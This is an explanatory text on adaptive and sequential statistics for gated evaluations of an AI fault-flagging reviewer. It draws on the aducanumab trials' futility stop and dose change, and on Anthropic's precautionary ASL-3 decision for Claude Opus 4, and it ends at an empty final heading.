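For every change to Stage B, the team should record the date, the reason, who approved it, and what each person involved had seen by then. It should file this record before anyone analyses data under the new plan, and also report the result under the old plan where still possible. Even then, a change can make the results harder to interpret, as a change of dose did in the trials of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab.

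The draft guideline ICH E20 covers only planned changes, and neither the vaccine trial's change nor Gringras's addendum was planned. But the guideline's reasoning about what data people have seen also applies to unplanned changes, and the table uses that reasoning for Stage B.

| What the people deciding have seen | Example | Effect on type I error |
|---|---|---|
| No results from the experiment | Funding is cut, so the team plans fewer tasks | None |
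| Results for both arms together | People catch 60% of faults overall instead of 74%, so the team raises the sample from 630 to about 785 per arm | Very small |
| Results by arm | The gain is smaller than expected, so someone asks for more tasks | Can more than double it |

In the second row, the team needs more tasks because a catch rate nearer to 50% varies more by chance. The new number of tasks depends on that variation and on the 8-point gain the team originally set out to detect, so the team chooses it without comparing the arms.

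The warning in the last row comes from the FDA text of the guideline, and a simple case shows how bad it can get. Suppose a team looks at its results once, chooses whatever final sample gives it the best chance of success, and then tests all the data at the usual threshold of 1.96. If there is no real effect, the highest possible chance of a false positive is

$$\alpha + \tfrac{1}{4}\,e^{-1.96^2/2} \approx 6.2\%$$

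instead of 2.5%. When the result is just short of the threshold, the team adds a few tasks and hopes for luck. When it is poor, the team adds so many that the bad start hardly counts.

### A weighted combination test for Stage B

A committee can still enlarge an experiment after seeing results by arm, if the analysis treats the old and new data separately. Statisticians developed the methods for this in the 1990s.

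Suppose that at the second look, people with help have caught 323 of 420 faults and people without help have caught 300. The gain is 5.5 points and Z is 1.81, below the boundary of 2.511, so the experiment continues. If the true gain is 5.5 points, the remaining 210 tasks per arm give only a 65% chance of success. The committee thinks a gain of this size would still be worth having and asks for more tasks.

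In the original plan, the final Z statistic would have combined two independent parts, weighted by the square roots of their shares of the data:

$$Z = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{3}}\;Z_{\text{old}} + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3}}\;Z_{\text{new}}$$

Here $Z_{\text{old}}$ comes from the first 420 tasks per arm and $Z_{\text{new}}$ only from later tasks. The combination test keeps these weights even if the number of new tasks changes. If the AI reviewer makes no difference, $Z_{\text{new}}$ varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1, whether it comes from 210 tasks or 2,000. The combined Z therefore has the same distribution as under the original plan, and the final boundary of 1.993 remains valid.

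To cross that boundary, the new tasks need a Z of at least

$$\frac{1.993 - \sqrt{2/3}\times 1.81}{\sqrt{1/3}} \approx 0.89$$

With 600 new tasks per arm instead of 210, the chance of this is 90% if the true gain is 5.5 points.

Suppose people then catch 452 of the 600 new faults with help and 437 without. The Z for the new tasks is 0.99 and the combined Z is 2.05, so the experiment succeeds. But an ordinary test on all 1,020 tasks per arm gives a Z of 1.92, which is below 1.993. The two tests disagree because the combination test gives the 600 new tasks the weight planned for 210. Each early task therefore counts about 1.7 times as much as a late one, although they are equally informative.

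This is the main objection to the method, and it is fair. A cautious team can require both tests to succeed, if it decides to do so before collecting the new data. In the example, the gate to Stage C would then stay shut. The extra condition can only lower the type I error, and with 600 new tasks it reduces the chance of success from 90% to about 86%.

The ordinary test is sometimes more lenient than the combination test. If Z had been only 0.9 at the second look, the original plan would have left a 1.5% chance of a false positive. An ordinary test after 600 new tasks would raise that chance to 3.2%, while the combination test would keep it at 1.5%. A team is most likely to ask for more data after a disappointing result like this.

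### The conditional error principle

The combination test is a special case of a more general rule, which Müller and Schäfer described in 2001. At the moment of a change, the statistician calculates the conditional error, which is the chance that the original plan would still produce a false positive, given the data so far. For a change at the second look of Stage B, it is

$$A(z) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{1.993 - \sqrt{2/3}\;z}{\sqrt{1/3}}\right)$$

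where $z$ is the Z statistic at that look. With a Z of 1.81, it is 18.7%. The team may replace the rest of the experiment with any other design, as long as the new design's own chance of a false positive is at most 18.7%.

That figure is much higher than the alpha of 2.5% because it applies only to experiments that have already reached a Z of 1.81. For most experiments without a real effect, the conditional error at this point is far below 1%. Its average over all possible interim results, plus the chance of having already stopped for success, is 2.5%. If the new design's chance of a false positive never exceeds the conditional error, that total cannot rise.

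The principle also allows changes other than a new sample size. For example, the committee could add a look halfway through the 600 new tasks, allocating a conditional error of 5% to that look and the remaining 13.7% to the last one. The Z thresholds for the new tasks would then be 1.64 after 300 per arm and 1.09 after 600. This split is slightly conservative because the two looks share data. If the team makes its change at the first look instead, the conditional error must include the chance of crossing either of the two later boundaries.

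The statistician can calculate the conditional error only if the original plan had exact boundaries, so this method cannot repair a vague protocol. Tasks that people have reviewed but experts have not yet graded no longer count as new data if the committee has seen anything about them, such as how confident the reviewers were. The team also has to repeat the calculation for the claim about false alarms, because the gate depends on that claim too.

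Unplanned use of these methods should remain an emergency measure. According to the FDA text, the protocol should include the rules for combining evidence from different stages. The Stage B team can easily specify the weights in the protocol before the first task, which would make a later increase in sample size a planned adaptation. Doing so would do no harm if the committee never used the option.

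### When a new model version is a new experiment

Medical statisticians could usually assume that a drug stayed the same throughout a trial, but an AI reviewer may change several times a year. Suppose a better version comes out after the second look of Stage B, and the team uses it for the remaining 210 tasks per arm.

The combination test still controls the type I error, but its null hypothesis is now that neither version helps. Rejecting it shows only that at least one of them does. If the old version had reached a Z of 2.4 at the second look, just short of the boundary, the new tasks would need a Z of only 0.06. A new version that gave people no help would reach that 48% of the time, and the gate would then open for it almost entirely on the evidence for the old version.

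The answer depends on what the gate is meant to establish. If Stage C will use the new version, the team needs evidence about that version. Testing it only on its own 210 tasks at the usual threshold gives a 46% chance of detecting an 8-point gain. Reaching 90% takes 630 tasks per arm again, which amounts to a new experiment.

The team could instead define the treatment in the protocol as whichever version the company currently supplies. Updates are then part of the plan, and the result describes the service over the course of the experiment. This may be more useful for a company that updates its tools every month, but it cannot support a claim about the latest version, which might be worse than the earlier ones.

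Some updates are too small to justify starting again. To check, the team can run the new version on the 420 tasks that people have already reviewed with the old one, and compare the two versions' flags. If the flags match on all 420, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the share of similar tasks with different flags is 0.7%. People would see almost the same hints as before, so the catch rate could hardly change by more than that, and the team can treat the update as an amendment. If the flags differ on 10% of tasks, the catch rate could in principle shift by 10 points, more than the whole gain the team hopes for. A limit of 1% in the protocol would settle most cases. The comparison is valid only if the developers did not train the new version on those tasks.

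Every new version should also go through Stage A again, because a program scores those tasks and repeating them takes few resources. So should an unchanged model with a new prompt or new software around it. In Gringras's experiment, map-reduce lowered Opus's average safety score by 15.5 points although the model was the same.

Stage B contains other AI systems besides the reviewer. If the company updates the agents whose work people check, both arms receive the new kind of work at the same time, so random assignment keeps the comparison fair. The size of the gain may still change, so the team should report it separately for the periods before and after the update. A change in the grading is more dangerous if an AI system does part of it, because a shift in standards can look like a change in the catch rate. When Gringras had to rescore some answers, a planned check compared new and old labels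 from the same AI judge and found that they agreed on 98.3% of 10,870 labels. The Stage B team could run a similar check by regrading a random sample of old tasks after each update.

Teams may not know that a model has changed. Gringras found that 2,000 answers recorded under Gemini 3 Pro had come from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and excluded them. That removed all of Gemini's answers on sycophancy, the benchmark with the lowest scores, so Gemini's average of 89.6% on direct questions can't be compared with the other models' averages. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends pinning, which means fixing the exact model version for the whole study. It also cites SPIRIT-AI, a guideline for medical AI trial protocols, which calls for investigators to plan for updates before they begin.

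Pinning works only while the supplier keeps the old version available. The Stage B team should get the supplier to commit to keeping it available for the whole experiment, and should log the version the supplier reports for every task. If the supplier withdraws the version after the second look anyway, the team can still analyse the 420 tasks per arm it already has. The conditional error principle allows a smaller final sample as well as a larger one, but with no new tasks, the experiment succeeds only if its Z has already crossed 2.511.

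## The aducanumab trials: a futility stop that later data contradicted

Aducanumab is an antibody that removes amyloid plaques, the protein deposits that build up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. Biogen tested it in two identically designed trials, EMERGE with 1,638 patients and ENGAGE with 1,647. Patients with early Alzheimer's disease received monthly infusions of a high dose, a low dose or a placebo for a year and a half. The main outcome was the change in a score from 0 to 18. According to *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer's Disease*, a clinician rates the patient's impairment in six areas, such as memory and personal care, and adds up the ratings to get the score.

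Biogen stopped both trials on 21 March 2019 because an interim analysis had predicted that they would fail. On 22 October, the company announced that EMERGE had succeeded and that it would apply for approval (Clinical Trials Arena). The table gives the results from all data collected before the stop. They come from the memo in which Dunn (2021), the head of the FDA's neuroscience office, explained the agency's decision. A negative difference means that patients on the drug declined less than patients on placebo.

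| Trial and dose | Difference from placebo (95% interval) | Relative to the decline on placebo | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMERGE, high | −0.39 (−0.69 to −0.09) | 22% less | 0.012 |
| EMERGE, low | −0.26 (−0.57 to 0.04) | 15% less | 0.09 |
| ENGAGE, high | 0.03 (−0.26 to 0.33) | 2% more | 0.83 |
| ENGAGE, low | −0.18 (−0.47 to 0.11) | 12% less | 0.23 |

A futility stop ends an experiment because it is unlikely to show the effect it was designed to detect. Biogen planned one futility analysis, for when about half the patients had had time to complete the 78 weeks. The trials would count as futile if conditional power was below 20% for both doses in both trials. The independent data monitoring committee could also consider other data.

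### Deriving conditional power

Conditional power, the chance of final success that the beta-blocker trial's committee calculated, depends on an assumption about the data still to come. Suppose the Z statistic is $Z_t$ at information fraction $t$. As in the combination test, the final Z weights the old and new data by the square roots of their planned shares:

$$Z_{\text{final}} = \sqrt{t}\;Z_t + \sqrt{1-t}\;Z_{\text{new}}$$

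Only $Z_{\text{new}}$ is still unknown. Let $\theta$ be the average final Z that a full experiment would produce if the assumed effect were real. Because Z grows with the square root of the amount of data, $Z_{\text{new}}$ varies around $\theta\sqrt{1-t}$ with a standard deviation of 1. The chance that the final Z exceeds a threshold $c$ is therefore

$$\text{CP} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{t}\;Z_t + (1-t)\,\theta - c}{\sqrt{1-t}}\right)$$

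Suppose Z is 0.5 at the first look of Stage B, a gain of about 2 points after 210 of 630 tasks per arm. The old data then contribute $\sqrt{1/3}\times 0.5$, or 0.289, to the final Z. With a final threshold of 1.96, the answer depends on $\theta$:

- If the planned gain of 8 points is real, $\theta$ is 3.24. The fraction is (0.289 + 2.160 − 1.960)/0.816, or 0.60, and conditional power is 73%.
- If the current trend continues, $\theta$ is $0.5/\sqrt{1/3}$, or 0.866. The fraction is (0.289 + 0.577 − 1.960)/0.816, or −1.34, and conditional power is 9%.
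- If the AI reviewer has no further effect, $\theta$ is zero and conditional power is 2%.

With Stage B's own final boundary of 1.993, the first two figures would be 71% and 8%. A team with a 20% limit would stop under one assumption and continue under the other, using the same fault counts. The current trend is mostly noise this early, although it sounds like the more neutral choice. The 95% interval for the gain runs from about −6 to 11 points, and an AI reviewer that truly adds 8 points would have a Z of 0.5 or lower at the first look about 9% of the time.

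### How pooling hid a promising trial

Biogen's analysts pooled the data from both trials to estimate the drug's effect on the remaining patients. This was defensible for two trials with the same design, since a pooled estimate varies less by chance than an estimate from either trial alone, but it works only if the effects are similar. At the interim analysis, patients on the high dose had declined 18% less than those on placebo in EMERGE and 15% more in ENGAGE. These effects nearly cancelled out when pooled, so the analysts calculated EMERGE's chance of success as though its remaining patients would get almost no benefit from the drug.

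Biogen later repeated the calculation using each trial's own trend and found that conditional power for the high dose was 59% in EMERGE and 0% in ENGAGE. By the formula, a trial halfway through with a conditional power of 59% on its own trend has only about 10% if later patients get no benefit, which shows how much pooling can matter. Since the rule required all four comparisons to fall below 20%, EMERGE's result alone would have kept both trials going. According to Dunn, Biogen and the FDA agreed in June 2019 that it would have been better not to declare futility.

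The biostatistician Scott Emerson (2022), in *A Case Study in What Can Go Wrong*, found two versions of the rule. The first declared the trials futile if each had less than a 20% chance of success, and the second if the chance that both would succeed was below 20%. The trials' chances of success were 59% and 0%, so they would continue under the first version and stop under the second. As with the disputed patient in APEX, a test run on made-up data could have revealed the ambiguity, provided that the data included two trials with conflicting results.

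The interim analysis also used old data, with a cutoff of 26 December 2018. It excluded patients who had not yet had time to complete the trial, although the analysis plan did not mention this exclusion. By the cutoff, 57% of patients in ENGAGE and 49% in EMERGE had had time to finish. Emerson estimates that 15% to 20% more information was available by March, and would have looked at it before accepting the committee's advice.

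### The change of dose

About two thirds of the patients carried a gene variant, ApoE ε4, that makes brain swelling and small bleeds more likely on this drug, so Biogen first limited the high dose to 6 mg per kilogram for carriers and 10 mg for everyone else. A smaller study then suggested that carriers could tolerate more if the dose rose gradually, and in March 2017 an amendment called Version 4 raised their target to 10 mg. ENGAGE had enrolled faster, so by then more of its patients had finished most of their treatment.

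Anyone who completed 78 weeks by 26 December 2018 must have started by late June 2017. The interim analysis therefore relied almost entirely on patients who enrolled before the dose change or in the three months after it. If a higher dose worked better, their results would understate the benefit to later patients, and a projection based on their trend would be too pessimistic. Emerson argues that Biogen should have revised the futility rule when it changed the dose, and says he would have dropped the futility analysis.

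The same thing would happen in Stage B if the team improved the AI reviewer after the first 210 tasks. Even if an amendment protected the type I error, a futility rule that projects the old version's results forward would no longer make sense.

### Choosing a futility rule for Stage B

A futility rule saves work when a method is useless, but it sometimes ends an experiment that would have succeeded. The table shows this trade-off for three rules in Stage B, each used alone and with one test for success at the end. Conditional power is calculated here as if the current trend will continue.

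| Stop for futility if | AI reviewer makes no difference: stopped | True gain of 8 points: stopped | Power for a gain of 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | None | None | 90% |
| Conditional power is below 20% at the first look | 77% | 13% | 82% |
| People with help have done worse than people without at the first look | 50% | 3% | 88.5% |
| Conditional power is below 20% at the second look | 89% | 7% | 87% |

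A limit of 20% reduces power much more at the first look than at the second, because early trends are less reliable. Emerson makes the same point about conditional power in general and advises against using the same limit at every look. For a trial halfway through, the rule he usually recommends would stop only if conditional power fell below 1.5%, compared with Biogen's 20%.

The team could reasonably combine the last two rules, stopping at the first look only if people with AI help are doing worse than those without it, and at the second if conditional power is below 20%. Power would still be about 86%, and nine in ten trials of a useless AI reviewer would stop by 420 tasks per arm. To get back to 90% power, the team would have to plan more tasks from the start.

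### Binding and non-binding rules

A team must follow a binding futility rule but may override a non-binding one. If the AI reviewer makes no difference, the 20% rule at the second look stops some experiments that would otherwise have crossed the final threshold of 1.96 by chance. Stopping them cuts the false-positive rate from 2.5% to about 2.2%. A team that commits to always stopping can therefore lower the threshold to about 1.89 and still have a false-positive rate of 2.5%.

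The lower threshold is valid only because experiments with a poor start are stopped before the end. Suppose the rule requires a stop, but the team continues because somebody argues that the last batch of tasks was unusual. If teams did this every time, experiments with a poor start could still pass the 1.89 threshold at the end, and the false-positive rate would be 2.9%. Even one override removes the guarantee on the false-positive rate, because nobody can say how often the team would have continued with other data.

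Under a non-binding rule, the threshold stays at 1.96, as if there were no futility rule. The false-positive rate is then 2.2% if the team always follows the rule and 2.5% if it never does. ICH E20 states a preference for non-binding rules because, according to the FDA text, decisions about stopping for futility are usually not algorithmic and may have to take account of safety or other evidence of benefit. A non-binding rule is clearly better for Stage B, because a binding rule would lower the threshold by only 0.07 and the team would lose the right to use its judgement.

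Biogen's futility rule was non-binding, and the interim analysis did not allow the company to declare success, so it used up no alpha. Emerson, who is otherwise harshly critical of the company, accepts that the futility stop did not change how to interpret the final estimates and p-values. The estimates were less precise, however, because the trials ended with only about three quarters of their planned information.

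### What a futility stop shows

A futility stop is based on a forecast of how the experiment will end, so any conclusion about the treatment has to come from the confidence interval. If the Stage B team stopped at the first look with a Z of 0.5, the interval would be −6 to 11 points. That still includes the 8-point gain the team had hoped for, so it could not report that the AI reviewer does not help. If the team stopped at the second look with a Z of zero, the interval would be about −6 to 6 points, which is fairly good evidence against a gain of 8 points but not against a gain of 4.

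Emerson recommends stopping only when the data have convincingly ruled out an effect large enough to matter and the stopping rule reduces power only slightly. A team that stops earlier to save money may have a sound reason, but it should describe the result as inconclusive so that others don't abandon related work based on a forecast. According to *FDA-Approved Passive Immunization Treatments Against Aβ in Alzheimer's Disease*, Biogen's futility analysis also led to the end, in July 2019, of EVOLVE, a separate study of how to manage the drug's side effects.

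### The FDA statisticians' objections and the approval

Tristan Massie, the FDA's statistical reviewer, recommended against approval. He objected mainly that only the planned analyses were valid, and that they gave one positive and one negative trial. In his view, exploring the data afterwards to explain why ENGAGE failed could not turn that trial into supporting evidence.

Massie also questioned the secondary outcomes in EMERGE, which all favoured the high dose. The trial plan tested the low dose on the main outcome after the high dose, and the low dose failed. Massie thought this failure ended all further testing, while Biogen argued that testing could continue for the high dose alone. Massie calculated that Biogen's approach allowed up to a 9.75% chance of at least one false positive across doses and outcomes. Kevin Krudys, the clinical reviewer, replied that the chance of a false positive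 on the main outcome was still limited to 5%.

A third objection concerned the placebo group. Among carriers in EMERGE, placebo patients who joined after Version 4 declined much faster than those who joined earlier, and Massie suspected that this had produced the apparent benefit. Krudys answered that the difference between the high dose and placebo was 0.35 points before Version 4 and 0.38 after it. Krudys had the better argument, because a benefit caused by faster decline on placebo should have been much larger after Version 4.

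The statisticians called for a new trial, according to Pink Sheet's *Biogen's Aducanumab*. The clinical and clinical pharmacology reviewers recommended full approval. On 6 November 2020 the FDA asked its advisory committee whether EMERGE, on its own, was strong evidence that the drug worked. One member voted yes, eight voted no and two were uncertain, BioSpace (2020) reported. Asked whether EMERGE could serve as the primary evidence of effectiveness, ten voted no and one was uncertain.

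The FDA approved the drug anyway on 7 June 2021, but on different grounds. *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer's disease* (Dunn, 2021), a letter to the committee's chair, explained that the agency had used accelerated approval, which can rest on a surrogate outcome if a later trial checks the benefit. The surrogate was the reduction in amyloid plaques, which was clear in both trials. Yet at the committee's meeting, as Emerson recalls, Dunn had said that the agency was not using amyloid as a surrogate for efficacy. ENGAGE gave reason to doubt the surrogate, because the high dose removed plaques without slowing decline. In EMERGE, the correlation between plaque reduction and slower decline in individual patients was only 0.19. Scans showed swelling or small bleeds in the brain in 41% of patients on the high dose and 10% on placebo, though most had no symptoms.

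Several committee members resigned. Biogen set the price at $56,000 a year and halved it in December 2021, the same month the European Medicines Agency recommended refusing approval. In April 2022 Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people, limited coverage to patients in randomised trials. That December, the US House of Representatives' *Aduhelm Investigation* (2022) published records of the FDA's dealings with Biogen, including the agency's internal review of them. Biogen had begun a follow-up trial called ENVISION (*Clinical trials of new drugs for Alzheimer disease*). In January 2024 it gave up the drug and ended ENVISION early, so that trial will not show which of the first two was right.

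### A real effect or chance

One explanation is that the drug works at the higher dose, but too few patients in ENGAGE received enough of it. The high dose removed more plaque in EMERGE than in ENGAGE. Patients in ENGAGE who received more of the full dose did about as well as similar patients in EMERGE. ENGAGE's poor result came mostly from people who had enrolled before Version 4. FDA reviewers also found that ENGAGE's high-dose group happened to include more patients whose disease progressed unusually fast.

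This account has weak points. In ENGAGE, 22% of high-dose patients received all 14 possible infusions at 10 mg, compared with 29% in EMERGE, a small gap to explain why EMERGE showed a 22% benefit and ENGAGE showed none. Krudys's figures of 0.35 and 0.38 also suggest that the amendment changed little within EMERGE, although many patients who enrolled before it later moved up to the higher dose. Patients who receive every infusion also differ from those who pause because of side effects, so comparing them loses the protection of random assignment. For this reason, Emerson rejects both such comparisons and the removal of fast progressors after the fact.

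The other view is that EMERGE was a lucky result. Its p-value of 0.012 is weaker evidence when there are two trials to choose from, because if the drug did nothing, the better of the two would reach 0.012 or lower about 2.4% of the time. Emerson also counts 26 earlier treatments aimed at amyloid that had failed. The agreement among EMERGE's outcomes is some evidence that the drug worked, but the outcomes came from the same patients, so a placebo group that did worse by chance could have affected all of them.

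The high-dose results of the two trials differ by 0.42 points, with a p-value of about 0.05, so chance could account for the difference even if the drug had the same effect in both. Averaging the trials, weighted by their precision, gives a benefit of 0.17 points for the high dose (95% interval from −0.04 to 0.38) and 0.22 points for the low dose. Because the low dose did at least as well as the high dose, differences in dosing are a weak explanation for the trials' different results. A small effect at both doses, with good luck in EMERGE and bad luck in ENGAGE, fits these numbers better than either of the opposing views, though the drug may have no effect at all. Lecanemab, another antibody that removes plaques, slowed decline by 27% in a trial reported in 2022, which makes a real effect of aducanumab more plausible but is evidence about a different drug.

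The most direct test would have been a new trial with three groups, on 6 mg, 10 mg and placebo from the start. The 10 mg group should have done clearly better than the 6 mg group if dose was the explanation, and neither should have differed much from placebo if the EMERGE result was luck. Emerson suggests a withdrawal trial, which is easier to justify to patients who believe the drug helps them. Everyone takes the drug first, and the investigators then randomly assign those who tolerate it and seem to benefit either to continue or to switch to placebo. Such a trial can show whether continuing the drug helps, but not which starting dose is best.

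### When two AI experiments disagree

Suppose two offices of the company each run the whole of Stage B, analysing the data once at the end. The first finds a gain of 6 points with a Z of 2.4, and the second finds no gain. People in the first office will want to know what the second did wrong, and there will always be some difference they can blame, such as newer staff, harder tasks or an AI reviewer version from a different week.

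Before looking for a cause, the team should check how often only one of two identical experiments would succeed. This happens 18% of the time if each has 90% power, and 46% of the time if the true gain is 4 points, which gives each about 35% power. Even with a useless AI reviewer, at least one of the two succeeds about 5% of the time. Here, the 6-point difference between the offices has a p-value of about 0.09. The best single estimate is the average, a gain of 3 points with a 95% interval from about −0.4 to 6.4.

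The company should decide how to combine the experiments before either begins. If both must succeed, a useless AI reviewer passes once in 1,600 attempts, but one that adds 8 points passes only 81% of the time. If the company plans to pool the data, it has one larger experiment with more power, but it should still report each office's results separately. If either success is enough to open the gate, the type I error doubles. In this example, the gate to Stage C stays shut under the first two rules, because one experiment failed and the pooled Z is only about 1.7.

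If the effect may differ between the two offices, the futility rule should use conditional power calculated separately from each office's data, and a poor trend in one office should not stop the experiment in the other.

An AI team can investigate the split more easily than Biogen could, by running the same version of the AI reviewer on both offices' tasks and comparing the share of faults it flags. If it flags 90% of the faults in the first office's tasks and 60% in the second's, the tasks probably differ in difficulty. If it flags the same share in both, the split more likely comes from how people used the flags, or from chance. This comparison can only suggest a cause. To test it, the team has to vary the suspected cause at random in a new experiment, for example by randomly assigning half the human reviewers to the first office's training and half to the second's.

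## Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 decision: an indeterminate result at a gate

An experiment can end as planned without answering the question at the gate, and someone still has to decide what happens next. Anthropic was in this position in May 2025, shortly before it released its model Claude Opus 4. Its policy required stricter safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain or make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic could not tell from its tests whether Opus 4 had reached that threshold, so it released the model with the stricter safeguards as a precaution.

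Anthropic calls these safeguards AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes two main parts. Separate AI systems called classifiers scan the model's inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of harmful information. Tighter security protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft. Earlier Claude models had run under the lighter ASL-2.

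### A small trial and two marks

Part of the evidence came from a trial with human participants, described in Anthropic's system card for the model. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan of the kind an attacker would need. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic compared AI help with the internet because the internet is the most accessible alternative.

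| Group | Average score | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Uplift is the average score with the model divided by the average score without it. Anthropic compared it with two thresholds. An uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and one of 5 or more would create significant additional risk.

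Opus 4's uplift was below the lower mark, so a team that looked only at the estimate would have concluded that the risk was acceptable. Anthropic considered the result too close to rule out the need for ASL-3. A rough confidence interval supports this. The system card does not define the ± figures, but if they are standard deviations $s$ among participants, and each group had $n = 9$ people, the standard error of the logarithm of the uplift is

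$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{s_{\text{AI}}^2}{\bar x_{\text{AI}}^2}+\frac{s_{\text{control}}^2}{\bar x_{\text{control}}^2}\right)} \approx 0.19$$

where $\bar x$ is a group's average score. The 95% interval then runs from about 1.8 to 3.6. If the ± figures are themselves 95% intervals, it runs from 1.4 to 4.4, and if they are standard errors, from 0.8 to 7.6. The lower mark of 2.8 is inside all three. On the first reading, a trial would need about 240 people per group to have an 80% chance of showing that a true uplift of 2.53 is below 2.8.

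The trial could have cleared a model, but it could hardly have shown that one had reached the upper mark. The control group averaged 25%, so even perfect scores in the other group would have given an uplift of only 4.

Anthropic also used two automated tests of long tasks. A score below 50% would count towards ruling out the threshold, a score above 80% would count towards having reached it, and anything between would call for more evaluation. Opus 4 scored 83% on one and 72% on the other. Some outside experts who tested the model found it different in kind from any they had seen before. But every participant in the human trial made critical errors, so the evidence was mixed. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven developers and lists only Anthropic as having run a trial to measure what people could do with its model.

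### A rule with three outcomes

Anthropic decided how to handle an unclear result before it got one. Its policy, as Anthropic summarised it at the time, required the stricter safeguards if a model reached the threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic also decided to use stricter safeguards on its next top model, whether or not it had found them necessary. It wanted them ready before they were needed, and it expected the first version of them to need improvement.

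OpenAI did the same in July 2025. It treated ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, as having reached its "High" level of biological capability and switched on the safeguards for that level, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

The general rule compares a confidence interval with the gate's limit. For a quantity that should be low, such as uplift or a miss rate:

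- **Pass:** the whole interval is below the limit.
- **Fail:** the whole interval is above the limit.
- **Indeterminate:** the interval includes the limit.

The third outcome needs a default action that the team chooses in advance. Without one, people who want to go ahead and people who want to stop can both correctly say that the other side hasn't proved its case about the system's safety, so whoever has more influence is likely to win.

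In Stage A, testing each null hypothesis in turn gives these three outcomes. The table shows how often each occurs with 299 tasks and a limit of 1%.

| True miss rate | Pass (no misses) | Indeterminate (1 to 6 misses) | Fail (7 or more misses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 26% | Almost 0 |
| 0.5% | 22% | 78% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 5% | 92% | 3% |
| 2% | 0.2% | 61% | 39% |
| 5% | Almost 0 | Under 1% | Over 99% |

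If a reviewer's rate is between 0.5% and 2%, the most likely outcome is indeterminate. The default for indeterminate results will therefore decide more cases than the limit does, and it deserves at least as much thought.

More data will narrow an interval but cannot resolve every unclear case. Anthropic set two thresholds, and a true uplift of 3.5 would fall between them no matter how many people took part. A team that uses two thresholds needs a default for the range between them as well.

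### What each default costs

A team can hold the system back, proceed with extra safeguards, or collect more data. Each option is wasteful or harmful in a different way.

| Default | Cost if the system is acceptable | Cost if it is not | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | The benefits lost while waiting | None from this system | Harm would be severe and hard to reverse |
| Go on with safeguards | The safeguards, and harmless work that they block | Whatever harm the safeguards miss | Tested safeguards exist and the team can still withdraw the system |
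| Collect more data | The tests and the delay | The tests, the delay and some chance of a wrong pass | Tests are quick and cheap |

Waiting to determine Opus 4's status would have delayed Anthropic's most capable model, possibly for months, since according to Anthropic a model's status takes longer to determine as it gets closer to a threshold. The safeguards were ready and could be tightened or removed later, so going ahead with them was a reasonable default. It would have been a poor default for a company about to publish its model's weights, because downloaded copies cannot be recalled.

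Stage C shows how to compare the consequences numerically. Suppose the team finishes its 300 live tasks without triggering the alarm but counts five harmful events. The confidence interval for the rate, allowing 5% error on each side, runs from about 0.7% to 3.5%. The team cannot tell whether the rate is still 1%, as it was before the AI reviewer, or has tripled.

As a safeguard, a second person could check each of the next 300 tasks without the AI reviewer. At two hours per task, this would take 600 hours. If the second person catches 70% of the faults that would otherwise do damage, and each harmful event takes 200 hours to repair, the check saves 420 hours of repair work when the rate of harmful events is 1% and 1,260 hours when it is 3%. The check saves more time than it takes if the chance of the higher rate is above about 21%.

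If the team thought both rates equally likely before Stage C, the chance of the higher rate is about 38% after five events, so the second check is worth having. After four events the chance is 17%, and the check would cost more than it saves. The team can do this calculation for every possible count before Stage C begins and write the results into the protocol. The starting odds are a guess and the repair cost is uncertain, but people can argue about them more honestly before they know the count.

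### One miss in Stage A

Suppose the team had planned Stage A with 400 tasks instead of 299, and the AI reviewer missed one fault. The observed miss rate is 0.25%, a quarter of the 1% limit, but the one-sided 95% lower and upper bounds are about 0.01% and 1.2%. The team has not shown that the reviewer meets the limit, and it has no good evidence that the reviewer exceeds it.

Collecting more data is the natural default here, because a program scores each task at once and nobody is at risk. But the way the team does it affects the chance of a wrong pass. Take the original plan of 299 tasks and suppose one miss occurs. Somebody works out that one miss in 473 tasks would have been good enough under a plan with that size, and proposes running another 174. A reviewer that misses exactly 1% of faults now has two ways of passing:

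$$0.99^{299} + \left(299 \times 0.01 \times 0.99^{298}\right)\times 0.99^{174} \approx 0.050 + 0.026 = 0.076$$

The first term is the chance of passing at once. The second is the chance of one miss in the first 299 tasks followed by none in the next 174. The total is 7.6%, compared with the 5% the team promised.

The figure of 473 is correct only for a team that would have run all 473 tasks regardless of the early results. That team cannot pass after 299 clean tasks, because the reviewer might still miss two faults in the remaining tasks. A team that extends its test can pass after 299 clean tasks, and it also gets a second chance if it doesn't.

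The conditional error principle cannot justify this extension. After one miss, the original plan could no longer end in a pass, so its remaining risk of a false positive was zero. The principle does not allow a new design to exceed that risk.

A planned extension avoids the problem. For example, the protocol could pass the reviewer if it completes 350 tasks without a miss, or if it misses exactly one and then completes 164 more without a miss. A reviewer with a true miss rate of 1% would wrongly pass 4.99% of the time. A good reviewer that misses one fault in a thousand would pass 91% of the time, up from 74% under the original plan. This design requires 51 more tasks at the start. The e-process version of Stage A has the same advantage and can also continue after a second miss, but it needs 587 tasks to pass a reviewer with one miss.

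If the team planned no extension, it can repeat all of Stage A with 299 new tasks. Doing this after a single miss raises the overall chance of a wrong pass to 5.7%. That is less than with the improvised extension, because the reviewer has to complete many more tasks without a miss. Repeating the stage after any failed attempt raises the chance to 9.7%, so the team should limit the number of repeats and report every attempt. If the developers changed the reviewer between runs, the second run tests a different system, but the tasks must still be new because the developers may have fixed only the faults they had seen.

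### How Anthropic treats unclear results in 2026

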